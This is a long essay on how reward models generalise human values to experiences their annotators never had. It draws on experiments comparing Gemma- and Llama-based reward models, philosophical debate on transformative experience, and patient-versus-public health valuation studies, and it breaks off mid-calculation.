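The researchers began with ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the rest on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a response to questions that asked for a one-word answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is. They then compared the scores of words from two lists drawn up by psychologists, one covering *agency* (individual goals and achievement) and the other *communion* (relationships with other people).

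Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to agency words and Gemma-based models to communion words. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The highest-scoring answer was "Love" for the model built on Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Llama.

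The language models had the same leanings before they became reward models, and even before any training on human feedback. Christian and colleagues compared how likely Gemma and Llama were to answer with each word. In all 21 pairings of different sizes of the two models, "Freedom" was relatively more likely from Llama and "Love" from Gemma.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 choices from a dataset called Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, and never closed. With another dataset, they varied the number of choices from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took about 100,000 choices or more.

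The figure applies only to two values and two starting models, so even Community Alignment's more than 230,000 comparisons may not be enough to remove the differences in other cases. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two after 100,000 choices. A pair of reward models from another team still had a large gap after more than 630,000, although that team's method deliberately preserves part of the original language model, which may have preserved its values too.

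The experiment by Christian and colleagues shows that hiring a better pool of annotators may not be enough to change a reward model's values. It also suggests that pretraining matters most for questions the annotators did not judge. Annotators seldom have to choose between "Love" and "Freedom" as a one-word answer, so the reward models had to extend what they had learned from other choices, and they did so differently. The same may happen with any question that the annotators never judged, including questions about experiences that none of them have had. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, and the experiment did not test which starting model was closer to what any group of people thinks.

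### Groups that are missing from the survey

An auditor needs answers from a group to measure a reward model's alignment with it. The 60 groups in Elle's audit are defined by 12 traits that Pew routinely records, and losing one's sense of smell is not among them. Even if Pew asked about an experience that one person in a thousand has had, a poll of 5,000 people would include only about five who had had it, too few to estimate the distribution of that group's answers.

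The choice of questions in an audit matters as much as the choice of people. Suppose a reward model agreed perfectly with a group on 488 of the 493 questions and was as wrong as possible on the other five, which were about the group's own experience. Its alignment with the group would still be 0.99. An auditor would notice the problem only by looking at those five questions separately, and most surveys would not include them.

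Tests that change one feature of a prompt don't need a survey, but someone has to decide what effect the change should have. That is easy when it should have no effect, as with a user's race in a request for help with algebra. If an auditor adds to a recipe request that the user has lost their sense of smell, the scores probably should change, since texture and temperature now matter more. But to find out whether they change in the right way, the auditor would have to ask people who can't smell.

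## Arguments on whether the value of an unfamiliar experience can be inferred

If no annotator has lost their sense of smell, a developer could ask the annotators to imagine losing it. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn about an experience by imagining it. They usually discuss a person deciding whether to have a new experience, but a developer has a similar problem on behalf of users, because a value model's score for an experience that no annotator has had must be based on other things people know.

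### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by considering what they think it would be like for them. Her argument applies to many other experiences, and has four steps:

1. Some experiences teach people what they are like, and nobody can learn this without having them. Paul calls such experiences *epistemically transformative*.
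2. The value of such an experience to someone depends largely on what it is like for that person.
3. People normally estimate this value by imagining themselves in the situation, but they can't accurately imagine an experience if they don't know what it is like.
4. Someone who has not had the experience therefore can't assign it a value by imagining it.

One of Paul's cases is Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has read everything there is to know about colour. When she leaves and sees a red fire engine, she learns what red looks like. Paul argues that until then, Mary couldn't have known whether seeing red would make her joyful or afraid.

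In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) describes someone ordering breakfast in Thailand who likes pineapple and has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. This person has no value for durian to compare with the value of pineapple. Decision theorists call the value that someone places on an outcome its utility, and Paul says that the utility of tasting durian is "not defined" for this person.

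The diner can flip a coin because little depends on a breakfast, but Paul cares more about decisions that shape a life. In one example, a man who has been deaf from birth and has built much of his life around the Deaf community considers a cochlear implant, which would give him a form of hearing. In another, a couple consider having their first child, but much of what parenthood is like depends on their bond with one particular child, who doesn't exist yet. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes a "hole" in such decisions where the value of what the experience is like would normally go.

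Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, object that this argument would rule out far too many choices, since almost any choice carries some chance of a new experience. Accepting a first date, for example, could eventually lead to parenthood, so someone who can't put a value on parenthood couldn't rationally accept the date either. They think it is a mistake to infer "I can't estimate its value" from "I don't know what it is like". Few people know what a year in solitary confinement is like, but most know enough to want to avoid it.

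### When the experience changes what people value

Paul further claims that some experiences also change what people care about, and she calls these experiences *personally transformative*. Tasting durian teaches someone a flavour without changing the rest of their life, while becoming a parent often changes people's priorities. Such a change in priorities would be a problem even for someone who could predict every feeling perfectly.

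Her example is a person who doesn't want children and regards being child-free as part of who they are. All the evidence indicates that, once they had a child, they would think parenthood is the best way to live. Suppose this person now values a child-free life at +5 and parenthood at −4, but as a parent would value parenthood at +8. Even with no information missing, the person still has to decide which values should count.

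The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a proposal by Richard Pettigrew, who would combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves into a weighted average. If the present self has weight $w$ and the future parent has weight $1-w$, parenthood is worth

$$-4w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 12w$$

If the child-free life is worth +5 to every self, parenthood is better only when $w$ is below one quarter. Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves like other people. She also doubts that two selves with different values can be compared on a common scale. A developer who averages the preferences of different annotators faces the same difficulty.

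Someone might sincerely give opposite judgements of parenthood before and after having a child, and a developer could not learn whether the earlier or the later judgements should count by collecting more of both.

### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. He held that if all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any moral duty to prefer it, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill gave no weight to the preferences of people who knew only one of the two.

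A developer could apply this test by letting only annotators who have had both experiences compare them. That would work well for pineapple and durian, but it is much harder to say who is qualified to compare hearing with deafness. A woman who was born deaf and received an implant at 30 has known both, and so has a man who lost his hearing at 50. She may find the sounds from her implant tiring, while he may experience silence as a loss. They are equally qualified under the test but could give opposite answers. The test would also exclude people who have always been deaf and people who have always been able to hear, although most users who ask about implants may belong to one of these groups.

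Mill also required judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. He thought people who gave up intellectual pleasures for cruder ones had often lost the ability to enjoy the intellectual ones. This may sometimes be true, but if preferring the cruder pleasure counts as evidence that a judge is incapable, no judge's preference can count against the expected answer. A quality check that removes annotators for giving unexpected answers has the same fault.

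Letting the majority decide makes sense if the judges are looking for one correct answer, but there may not be one about whether durian tastes good. If 51% of people like it and 49% find it nauseating, knowing which side has the majority hardly helps someone deciding whether to order it for breakfast. That person needs to know the odds of liking it, and ideally what distinguishes the people who like it from the people who don't.

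The most serious problem is that an experience can change its judges. In another of Paul's cases, you have one chance to become a vampire, and all your friends and relatives have already done so. They tell you that it is wonderful, but that you can't understand why until you join them. They have been both human and vampire, so they pass Mill's test, and they all agree. But if becoming a vampire makes people like being one, they would agree whether or not their former selves would have approved. In a passage from Paul's book that Dougherty and colleagues quote, even a former vegetarian who was bitten against her will says she loves her new life.

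Judges provide better evidence if they can go back and forth between having an experience and not having it. Someone with a cochlear implant can switch it off for a day and compare, whereas a parent has to rely on memory, which may not be enough. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), a review of the debate, quotes David Sobel's 1994 point that people can know all the facts about something and still not appreciate their importance until an experience makes those facts vivid. That appreciation may also fade, so that a parent remembers the facts of a child-free life but no longer feels what was good about it.

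### Evidence from other people

Dougherty and colleagues agree with Paul that Mary can't know what an epistemically transformative experience is like before she has it. But they think she can estimate its value from what other people say and do, and from similar experiences of her own.

Their example of testimony is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Entry is free, and thousands of customers have gone in and had an experience that almost none of them can have had before. All of them say they valued it greatly. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she would be foolish to expect a bad time.

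Behaviour can be evidence of how good or bad an experience is, even without words. A dog that races along a beach, chases a gull and wags its tail is plainly enjoying itself, though no human knows what it is like to be a dog. Mary could likewise see that a severely depressed person who is eating and sleeping less is having a bad experience, even if she has never been depressed.

Vegemite is an example of an unfamiliar experience that can be judged by its resemblance to familiar ones. Someone who hears that it is intensely salty and savoury can compare it with soy sauce and anchovies, and will probably dislike it if they dislike both. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some idea of how parenthood would suit him. Similarly, most annotators can remember a heavy cold that left food almost tasteless for a few days, which gives them some idea of what losing their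 sense of smell would be like. But they knew that it would come back, and someone who has lost it permanently may not have that comfort.

Evidence of this kind can fill the gap in the breakfast decision. Suppose the diner values pineapple at +3, and would value durian at +6 if they liked it and −4 if they didn't. If half of all people like durian, its expected value is

$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-4) = +1$$

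Pineapple is then the better choice, and durian becomes equally good only when the chance of liking it reaches 70%. The diner can do this calculation without imagining the taste.

One of Paul's answers is that being around other people's children is not similar enough to having one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued that caring for a much younger sibling can teach someone a good deal about parenthood, and Paul replied that becoming a parent might not be transformative for such a person. This reply protects her argument but makes it less informative. If an experience is transformative only for people who have had nothing sufficiently like it, a developer can't use the argument to identify which annotators those are. Someone who raised a younger brother might be a useful judge of some questions about parenthood.

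Paul's main objection to relying on testimony is that it is an alien way to live. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable, having one simply because she knows it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre because Anne would be ignoring her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues don't, because on their view Anne has learned something new about how well parenthood would satisfy her own preferences and has changed her mind. This dispute is about how people should make decisions for themselves, but a developer who wants accurate scores only needs to know whether testimony is good evidence.

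The two sides are closer on this point than they first appear. In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul agreed that people can rationally rely on testimony about the Mystery Closet, and about durian when the odds are known. She thinks transformative experiences pose a special difficulty because people often differ widely in how they value the same one. Dougherty and colleagues reply that this variation is a familiar problem for anyone who uses evidence, and has nothing to do with the experience being new.

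Many decision theorists agree. Villiger explains that Paul's challenge depends on three assumptions: that people deliberate by consulting values and beliefs that are real mental states, that what an outcome feels like is central to its value, and that people have to assess this feeling by mental simulation. Yoaav Isaacs argues that, on the standard theory, a transformative choice is simply one with a lot of uncertainty. Others, including Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, deny that what an experience feels like has to be central to its value. For instance, someone might want children in order to raise good people and care much less about what each day is like.

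Villiger defends Paul by arguing that the unknown part of an outcome's value could always be large enough to outweigh everything known about it. That is possible, but a large possible value affects a decision only in proportion to its probability, and evidence from other people bears on that probability. The evidence-based replies therefore seem right when many people report on the experience and mostly agree. Experiments can test how well people imagine unfamiliar outcomes, and in a meta-analysis that Villiger cites, they did no worse than with familiar ones.

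### When hardly anyone has had the experience

The Mystery Closet is convincing because it has had thousands of customers. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens with fewer customers, even when all of them valued the experience. The right-hand column gives the largest share of the population that might not value it. If the share were any larger, everyone in a random sample of that size would value the experience less than 5% of the time.

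| People asked, all of whom valued the experience | Share of the population that might not |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 95% |

Three people who have had an experience could therefore all be enthusiastic about it even if most people would not value it. Their reports are probably even weaker evidence than this suggests, because people with rare experiences are seldom a random sample. For example, adults who choose cochlear implants presumably expect to benefit from them, so people who expect the opposite can't assume that these reports apply to them.

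The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related point made by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't put her chance of finding birth miraculous at 50%. A researcher with reports from thousands of women could look for differences like this and give her the figure for women who made the same choice. But if there were only six reports, splitting them by a single trait might leave three in each group, too few for a reliable estimate.

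Dougherty and colleagues accept that sparse or messy evidence is a difficulty. They borrow an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody can say exactly how likely the next item is to be toothpaste. Some philosophers think a reasonable person would give a range of probabilities here, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a single number.

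Watching behaviour is of limited help. A researcher could spend ten years observing the only person with some new sense and become certain that this person enjoys it, but a sample of one would provide little evidence about whether the next person would enjoy it too.

Resemblance is the only one of the three kinds of evidence that remains when nobody has had the experience, but a new sense is the hardest case for it. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a Mary who finds nearly every sight beautiful, loves novelty and longs to share other people's experiences. She could reasonably expect to enjoy seeing red, because it is another visual experience and one that most people have had. The man who has been deaf from birth has heard no sounds to compare with new ones. And a sense that no human has had couldn't satisfy Mary's longing to share other people's experiences.

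Some judgements about rare experiences are still safe. People can know that a new form of torture would be terrible without testimony from many victims, because it involves pain and they know what pain is like. Rachel McKinnon gives the example of people considering gender transition whose present lives are so painful that choosing to transition is rational, even though they don't know exactly what life afterwards would be like. In both cases, something familiar accounts for so much of the value that the unfamiliar part is unlikely to change the decision. Working out how much of an experience's value comes from its familiar parts requires some way of dividing that value up.

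### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes one. He starts from the observation that people reveal only a few of their values through what they do. He has never found a scorpion in his bedroom, so he has never had a chance to show that he wouldn't want one there. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want one either. A scorpion threatens people's health, and almost everyone values their health.

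Statistical patterns can also fill gaps, as when Spotify recommends a band to people whose tastes resemble those of its existing fans. However, de Font-Reaulx doubts that this works for very personal situations, or for events that have never happened before. He thinks a better method is to work out how an outcome would affect other things that a person values. The formula is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

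Here $V(o)$ is the total value that a person gives to an outcome $o$, and $r(o)$ is its intrinsic value, meaning how much the person values it for its own sake. The sum runs over other outcomes, $x_1$ to $x_n$, that $o$ would make more or less likely. Each impact is the expected value with regard to $x$ if $o$ happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Impact}(o,x) = {}& \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] \\ & - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]\end{aligned}$$

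The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what causes what.

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. To put invented numbers on it, suppose she values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. The impact is then

$$\big[(-10)(0.1) + (0)(0.9)\big] - \big[(-10)(0.4) + (0)(0.6)\big] = -1 + 4 = +3$$

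Miriam also dislikes injections, so being vaccinated has an intrinsic value of −0.5 for her. Its total value is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so she should want the vaccination. A value model could predict this even if she had never expressed an opinion about vaccines. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and the total value would be −0.5.

The inference also works backwards, from a choice to a value. If Miriam gets vaccinated, someone who knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes injections can conclude that she values flu at −1.67 or worse. Otherwise, cutting the risk by 0.3 would not have made up for the injection.

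Ordinary preference data contain little information about why people value things. We can't tell from a high score for "get vaccinated" whether Miriam cares about avoiding flu, pleasing her employer or something else. De Font-Reaulx thinks this has held back research on learning values. If a nasal spray became available, a value model that represented her reason could predict that she would want it, while one that had learned only that she likes injections against flu might get it wrong. Datasets that include annotators' written explanations could help supply these reasons.

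The formula would count lost wages twice if Miriam's −10 for flu already included them and they were also added as a separate impact. A simple sum also misses the extra value of things that are worth more together than apart, such as a violin and a bow. The formula also relies on a person's own beliefs, including mistaken ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help someone to smoke if they want to only because they wrongly think smoking is almost harmless. He proposes the formula but doesn't test it on data.

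### The intrinsic value of a new sense

De Font-Reaulx doesn't discuss gaining a new sense, but his formula can be applied to the deaf man considering an implant. Suppose the man values a particular job at +6 and thinks that hearing would raise his chance of getting it from 0.5 to 0.7. That impact is +1.2. He also values staying close to his Deaf friends at +10 and fears that the chance of this would fall from 0.9 to 0.7, an impact of −2. If nothing else is affected, then

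$$V(\text{hearing}) = r(\text{hearing}) + 1.2 - 2 = r(\text{hearing}) - 0.8$$

The effects on work and friendship can be inferred from things he already values. The remaining term, $r(\text{hearing})$, is how much he would value hearing for its own sake, which Paul says he cannot find out by imagining it. He is better off with the implant if this value is above 0.8 and without it if the value is below 0.8. The formula suggests that generalising from his other values reduces Paul's problem but does not solve it.

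Dougherty and colleagues distinguish between not knowing what an experience is like and not knowing which of several experiences one will have. They think Mary's difficulty is mostly that she doesn't know whether seeing red will be frightening, stressful or satisfying, all of which are feelings she already knows. The deaf man also knows delight and irritation, so he could add them to the sum as further outcomes and ask people with implants how often hearing brings each. This would turn part of $r(\text{hearing})$ into a question about probabilities, which testimony can help to answer.

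Paul would reply that delight at a sound is itself new to the deaf man. Dougherty and colleagues find this unconvincing, since feeling joy while seeing red would clearly be good for Mary. They are surely right that it would be good, but that doesn't establish how good, and the deaf man's decision depends on how good hearing would be for him. De Font-Reaulx also notes that people's basic values don't seem to consist only of pleasure and pain, so counting every familiar feeling could still leave out some intrinsic value.

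The calculation also assumes that the man's other values stay the same. If he came to care less about the Deaf community after a few years of hearing, the +10 for his friendships would no longer be correct. Better information about sound would not settle whether to use his present or his future values.

### Human-like representations

A machine learning model of human values can estimate the score of something unfamiliar from the scores of similar things, and the estimate depends on what the model treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether a system generalises better when it groups things as people do.

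Their simplest formula predicts the score of a new action from two actions that people have already rated:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_1 + y_2)}{\sigma^2 + c_p}$$

The two rated actions have scores $y_1$ and $y_2$, measured from the average, and similarity $c_p$ to each other. The new action has similarity $c$ to each of them, and every action has similarity $\sigma^2$ to itself. Suppose the known scores are 6 and 4, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $c_p$ is 0.5. If $c$ is 0.75, the predicted score is 5. If $c$ is 0.3, it is 2, and if $c$ is 0, it is 0. An action completely unlike anything people have rated is therefore predicted to be average, although nobody has judged it to be average.

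For the experiment, Wynn and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, mostly everyday ones such as paying for a cup of coffee or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Twenty people rated every action from 0 to 100 for morality, and other groups of twenty rated the actions for nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and enjoyability. Another 200 people judged how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers also obtained similarity scores from 20 language models. The correlation between a model's scores and people's judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

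A simple learning algorithm then used one model's similarity scores. It tried 25 of the actions, receiving a reward based on people's ratings each time, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The closer the similarity scores were to people's, the more moral the algorithm's choices among the unseen actions tended to be, with a correlation of 0.63 across the language models. The correlation was positive for nine of the ten qualities. For difficulty, it was −0.24, which Wynn and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. They suspect difficulty is the exception because the same action is hard for some people and easy for others.

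Enjoyability is the closest of the ten values to what Paul discusses, and it had the weakest of the nine positive correlations, at 0.23. Even when the algorithm used people's own similarity judgements, about 40% of its choices among the unseen actions scored below 50 for enjoyability, compared with fewer than 2% for morality. People may agree less about what is enjoyable than about what is wrong, or similar actions may differ more in how enjoyable they are.

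In a later version of the experiment, nine language models released by 2024, including GPT-4o, did the morality task directly. They hardly ever chose an immoral action, and the average morality of their choices was only weakly correlated (0.10) with how human-like their similarity scores were. They had probably learned this kind of moral judgement in training, so their success is weak evidence of how they would handle something really new.

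The 25 "unseen" actions were new only to the algorithm. The people who supplied the similarity judgements, all English speakers in the United States, already knew what it is like to buy coffee or go to a concert. If none of them had experienced an action, they would have had to guess how similar it was to the others. Wynn and colleagues found that mistakes about how similar new actions are to rated ones do more damage than mistakes about how similar the rated actions are to each other. If annotators think that losing the sense of smell is much like having a cold, a value model that relies on their similarity judgements will score the loss much like a cold, even if the model has learned perfectly what they think of colds.

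## Studies comparing people who have had an experience with people imagining it

Health economists and psychologists have measured how wrong people are when they imagine an unfamiliar condition by asking people with and without the condition to value it, then comparing their answers. Most of this research concerns illness and disability, because health agencies need such values to decide which treatments to pay for. The healthy participants were in much the same position as an annotator who can smell and has to judge advice for someone who can't, although none of the studies involved training a value model.

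### Putting a number on a state of health

One common method, the *time trade-off*, asks people how much of their remaining life they would give up in order to be well. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration*, a review of research on an eye disease, gives the example of a person who expects to live another 20 years and would give up 10 of them for perfect health. If someone expects $T$ more years and would give up $x$ of them, the value of their condition is

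$$U = \frac{T-x}{T}$$

which is 0.5 in this example. A person who would give up nothing gives the condition a value of 1, the same as perfect health.

Suppose a woman who has lost her sense of smell expects to live another 20 years and would give up one of them to get it back. Her condition then has a value of 19/20, or 0.95. A man of the same age who has always been able to smell imagines losing it and says he would give up three years, which gives a value of 0.85. The gap between them is 0.10, or two years of life out of 20.

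Researchers also use the *standard gamble*, which asks what risk of immediate death someone would accept for a chance of perfect health. A person who would accept a risk of up to 5% gives the condition a value of 0.95. On a *visual analogue scale*, people mark a point between the worst and the best health they can imagine.

### Patients and non-patients rating the same conditions

Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, pooled 30 studies in which patients and non-patients valued states of health, an analysis she first published with Stiggelbout in 2010. On average, patients' values were 0.05 higher than non-patients' with the time trade-off and 0.04 higher with the visual analogue scale. With the standard gamble, the difference was 0.01, which could easily be chance. Peeters thinks the difference was smaller because both groups dislike gambling with their lives, so their values bunch near 1.

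A gap of 0.05 is one year out of 20, much less than one might expect from the philosophers' examples. Patients' values were on average 0.20 standard deviations higher, measured against the spread of individual answers, but the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the standard deviation of the true difference across studies at about 0.36. If so, patients would give lower values than non-patients in about three comparisons out of ten.

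Peeters suspects that the gap depends on how severe the condition is and how much experience of it each group has, but she could not test either idea. She also left out studies of mental illness, where patients might well give lower values than the public, since low mood is part of depression and healthy people may not appreciate how bad it is.

The gap between patients and non-patients was much larger when patients valued their own health instead of a written description. In three time trade-off studies that did this, the patients' values were 0.24 higher. In the other 22, where both groups read a description, the difference was 0.02. Peeters suggests that people may value a state of health more when it is their own. Another possible explanation is that descriptions leave out whatever makes the condition bearable, so patients who rate a description partly set aside what they know. That would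 matter for preference data, because annotators usually have only a few lines of a prompt to work from. Three studies are too few to decide between these explanations.

On the visual analogue scale, the general public's values were 0.07 below patients', while those of health professionals and people answering on patients' behalf were about the same as patients'. Peeters attributes this similarity to the two groups' contact with patients. If she is right, a developer who couldn't recruit enough people with a rare condition might do fairly well by asking nurses who care for them.

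### Imagined mood and measured mood

Values like these are hard to check because there is no independent record of what a condition is worth, but mood is easier to check. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) measured the mood of people whose kidneys had failed and who needed a machine to filter their blood, usually for about three hours three times a week. In research from 1978, such patients had rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people had guessed 0.39. Riis and colleagues wanted to know which group was closer to the truth.

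They recruited 49 patients and 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute or two-hour period of the day, and the participant rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times. Participants also estimated their mood in a typical week and their mood in imagined situations. These are the averages:

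| | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate of a typical week, made at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without ever having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05 points, from 0.67 to −0.38. The measured difference between patients and healthy people was 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more, so patients may be slightly less happy than healthy people, but they are much happier than healthy people imagine. Most of the healthy participants had been told to imagine having already been on dialysis for at least a year, which reminded them not to picture the first week.

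Patients overestimated the difference too. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, but healthy people actually averaged 0.83. After years on dialysis, the patients were good judges of what it was like, but they misjudged being healthy, even though most of them had presumably once been healthy. This poses a difficulty for Mill's proposal that people who have had both of two experiences should decide between them.

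Only about 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined and answered a short questionnaire reported a similar average mood (0.74). All the patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, so the sample excluded anyone who had found it unbearable and stopped. This may make the patients look better adapted than people who start dialysis are on average.

When both groups imagined the same dialysis scenario, their answers differed by a quarter of the scale, compared with 2% in the time trade-off studies where both groups read a description. The results may be compatible, because someone can expect to be miserable on dialysis and still refuse to give up years of life to avoid it. But a developer would judge annotators' accuracy very differently depending on whether it asked them how a condition feels or what they would sacrifice to be free of it.

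### Adaptation, attention and the rating scale

Riis and colleagues think the main cause is that healthy people fail to anticipate that patients adapt to dialysis. Patients find new routines and stop noticing much of what bothered them at first.

Another possibility is that people who imagine a change pay too much attention to the change itself. Someone asked about life on dialysis might picture the machine and the diet, and forget that they would still watch the same television programmes and see the same relatives. This can produce the same gap as misjudging adaptation, but it is a separate error. A person could correctly predict how well they would get used to the machine and still forget how much of their week would have nothing to do with it. Riis and colleagues mention two earlier studies that make the attention explanation less plausible.

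The two groups might also use the scale differently. A patient whose standards have dropped may call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant", so equal scores could reflect different moods. *It Must be Awful for Them* reports that raters' own health, relative to the conditions they were rating, affected how they distinguished between them. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the gap between patients and the public comes from the measurement methods.

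Riis and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubted it because some of them had previously found a larger gap with scales whose points were well defined. Peeters's figures also give it little support. If loose use of the scale were the main cause, the gap should be wider on the visual analogue scale, which people can interpret as they like, than with the time trade-off, which uses years of life. The two gaps were almost the same, though they came from different sets of studies.

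What a developer should do depends on the cause. If annotators overlook how patients adapt, their judgements about dialysis are wrong, and patients' judgements would be better. If the two groups only use the scale differently, both may be right, and the developer needs to convert their ratings to a common scale before pooling them. Asking people to choose between two replies avoids the rating scale, but an annotator who imagines dialysis as misery will still prefer the more sorrowful reply.

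### Asking people who used to have the condition

A developer might try to avoid this problem by recruiting people who have recovered from a condition, since they have known life with it and without it. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested how such people value a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so waste collects in a bag. They surveyed 195 patients by post, including 100 who had since had their colostomies reversed, and recruited 567 members of the public online.

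Former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower time trade-off value than current patients did, and a similar value to people who had never had one. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients did not recall their experience accurately and instead relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. If so, an annotator who once had an experience may judge it no more accurately than one who never had it.

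However, this study compared different people at one point in time rather than following the same people from before the reversal to after it. Later work by some of the same researchers suggests another explanation. *Happily Hopeless* (2009), by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed new patients for six months after surgery. Of 71 patients who answered the first survey, 41 had operations that surgeons might later reverse and 30 had permanent ones. The two groups reported similar problems with symptoms.

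On a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), ratings from patients with permanent colostomies or similar operations rose from 5.57 to 6.89. Ratings from those with reversible ones went from 5.80 to 5.29, a change small enough to be due to chance. A separate measure of life satisfaction followed the same pattern. The researchers think hoping for a reversal can prevent people from coming to terms with their situation.

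The former patients in the 2006 study had all had reversible colostomies, so they may have been less happy at the time than people who knew theirs was permanent. Their low values may partly reflect accurate memories. In the six-month study, only 33 people provided usable ratings at both the beginning and the end, and cancer was more common in the permanent group, although the researchers adjusted for this. Following the same people before and after reversal would be the best way to find out how much they misremember.

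These findings also complicate the comparison between a cold and permanent loss of smell. A cold soon passes, so someone who has one has no reason to learn to enjoy food for its texture and temperature instead. An annotator who remembers a cold might therefore underestimate how well someone adjusts to losing their sense of smell for good.

### When people expect too much

People who have just suffered a loss can be too hopeful about how well they will adapt, although the research on dialysis might suggest that people always imagine a loss to be worse than it is. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2011) reports two studies of people facing new adversities, the first with 54 patients who had recently lost a limb. These patients expected to improve significantly on all three aspects of well-being that the researchers asked about, but they improved little.

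People can also overestimate how much an improvement in health will improve their lives. *Preoperative Treatment Expectations and Their Association with Postoperative Quality of Life*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Schulz and colleagues in which patients' quality of life rose after a transplant but remained below what they had expected. The shortfall was moderate for physical quality of life and small for psychological and social quality of life.

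Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared the life satisfaction that people predicted soon after a major life event with what the same people reported five years later. They found systematic errors in the predictions, which they attribute at least partly to unforeseen adaptation after widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage. Unforeseen adaptation makes predictions too pessimistic after the first three events and too optimistic after marriage.

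On disability, this result is in the opposite direction from that of the study of people who had lost a limb. The two studies may have measured different things over different periods, and "disability" covers conditions with very different prospects.

A developer who learns about the dialysis study might raise annotators' scores for life with any serious condition. This would bring the scores closer to the experience of people on dialysis. But if the annotators had recently lost limbs, it would make their predictions about their own futures even more optimistic. The right correction depends on the condition, how long the person has had it, whether it is permanent, who is making the judgement and whether the question is about mood or sacrifice. To estimate the correction, the developer would need reports from people who have the condition, and could then use those reports directly.

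### A stranger's report against one's own imagination

Paul's opponents argue that other people's reports can replace imagination, and a small experiment supports them. Gilbert (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date, and to rate it afterwards. When predicting, some had information about the man they would meet, while others knew only how much another student had enjoyed meeting him. Predictions based on the other student's reaction were more accurate, with roughly half the error, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*.

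Only 25 students took part in that experiment, but a second, in which 88 students received an evaluation from their peers, gave the same result. Yet both the students and independent judges thought information about the event would produce better predictions. A summary of later work for the National Science Foundation reports that the researchers repeated the result with a Korean sample, and that they found people believe friends' reports are more useful than strangers', although the two are equally useful.

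Gilbert's explanation is that people mostly enjoy the same things, and neighbours agree even more than people in general. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose each person's enjoyment of an event is a shared amount plus a personal difference, and the personal differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If you use the average report of $n$ people chosen at random as your prediction, your typical error is

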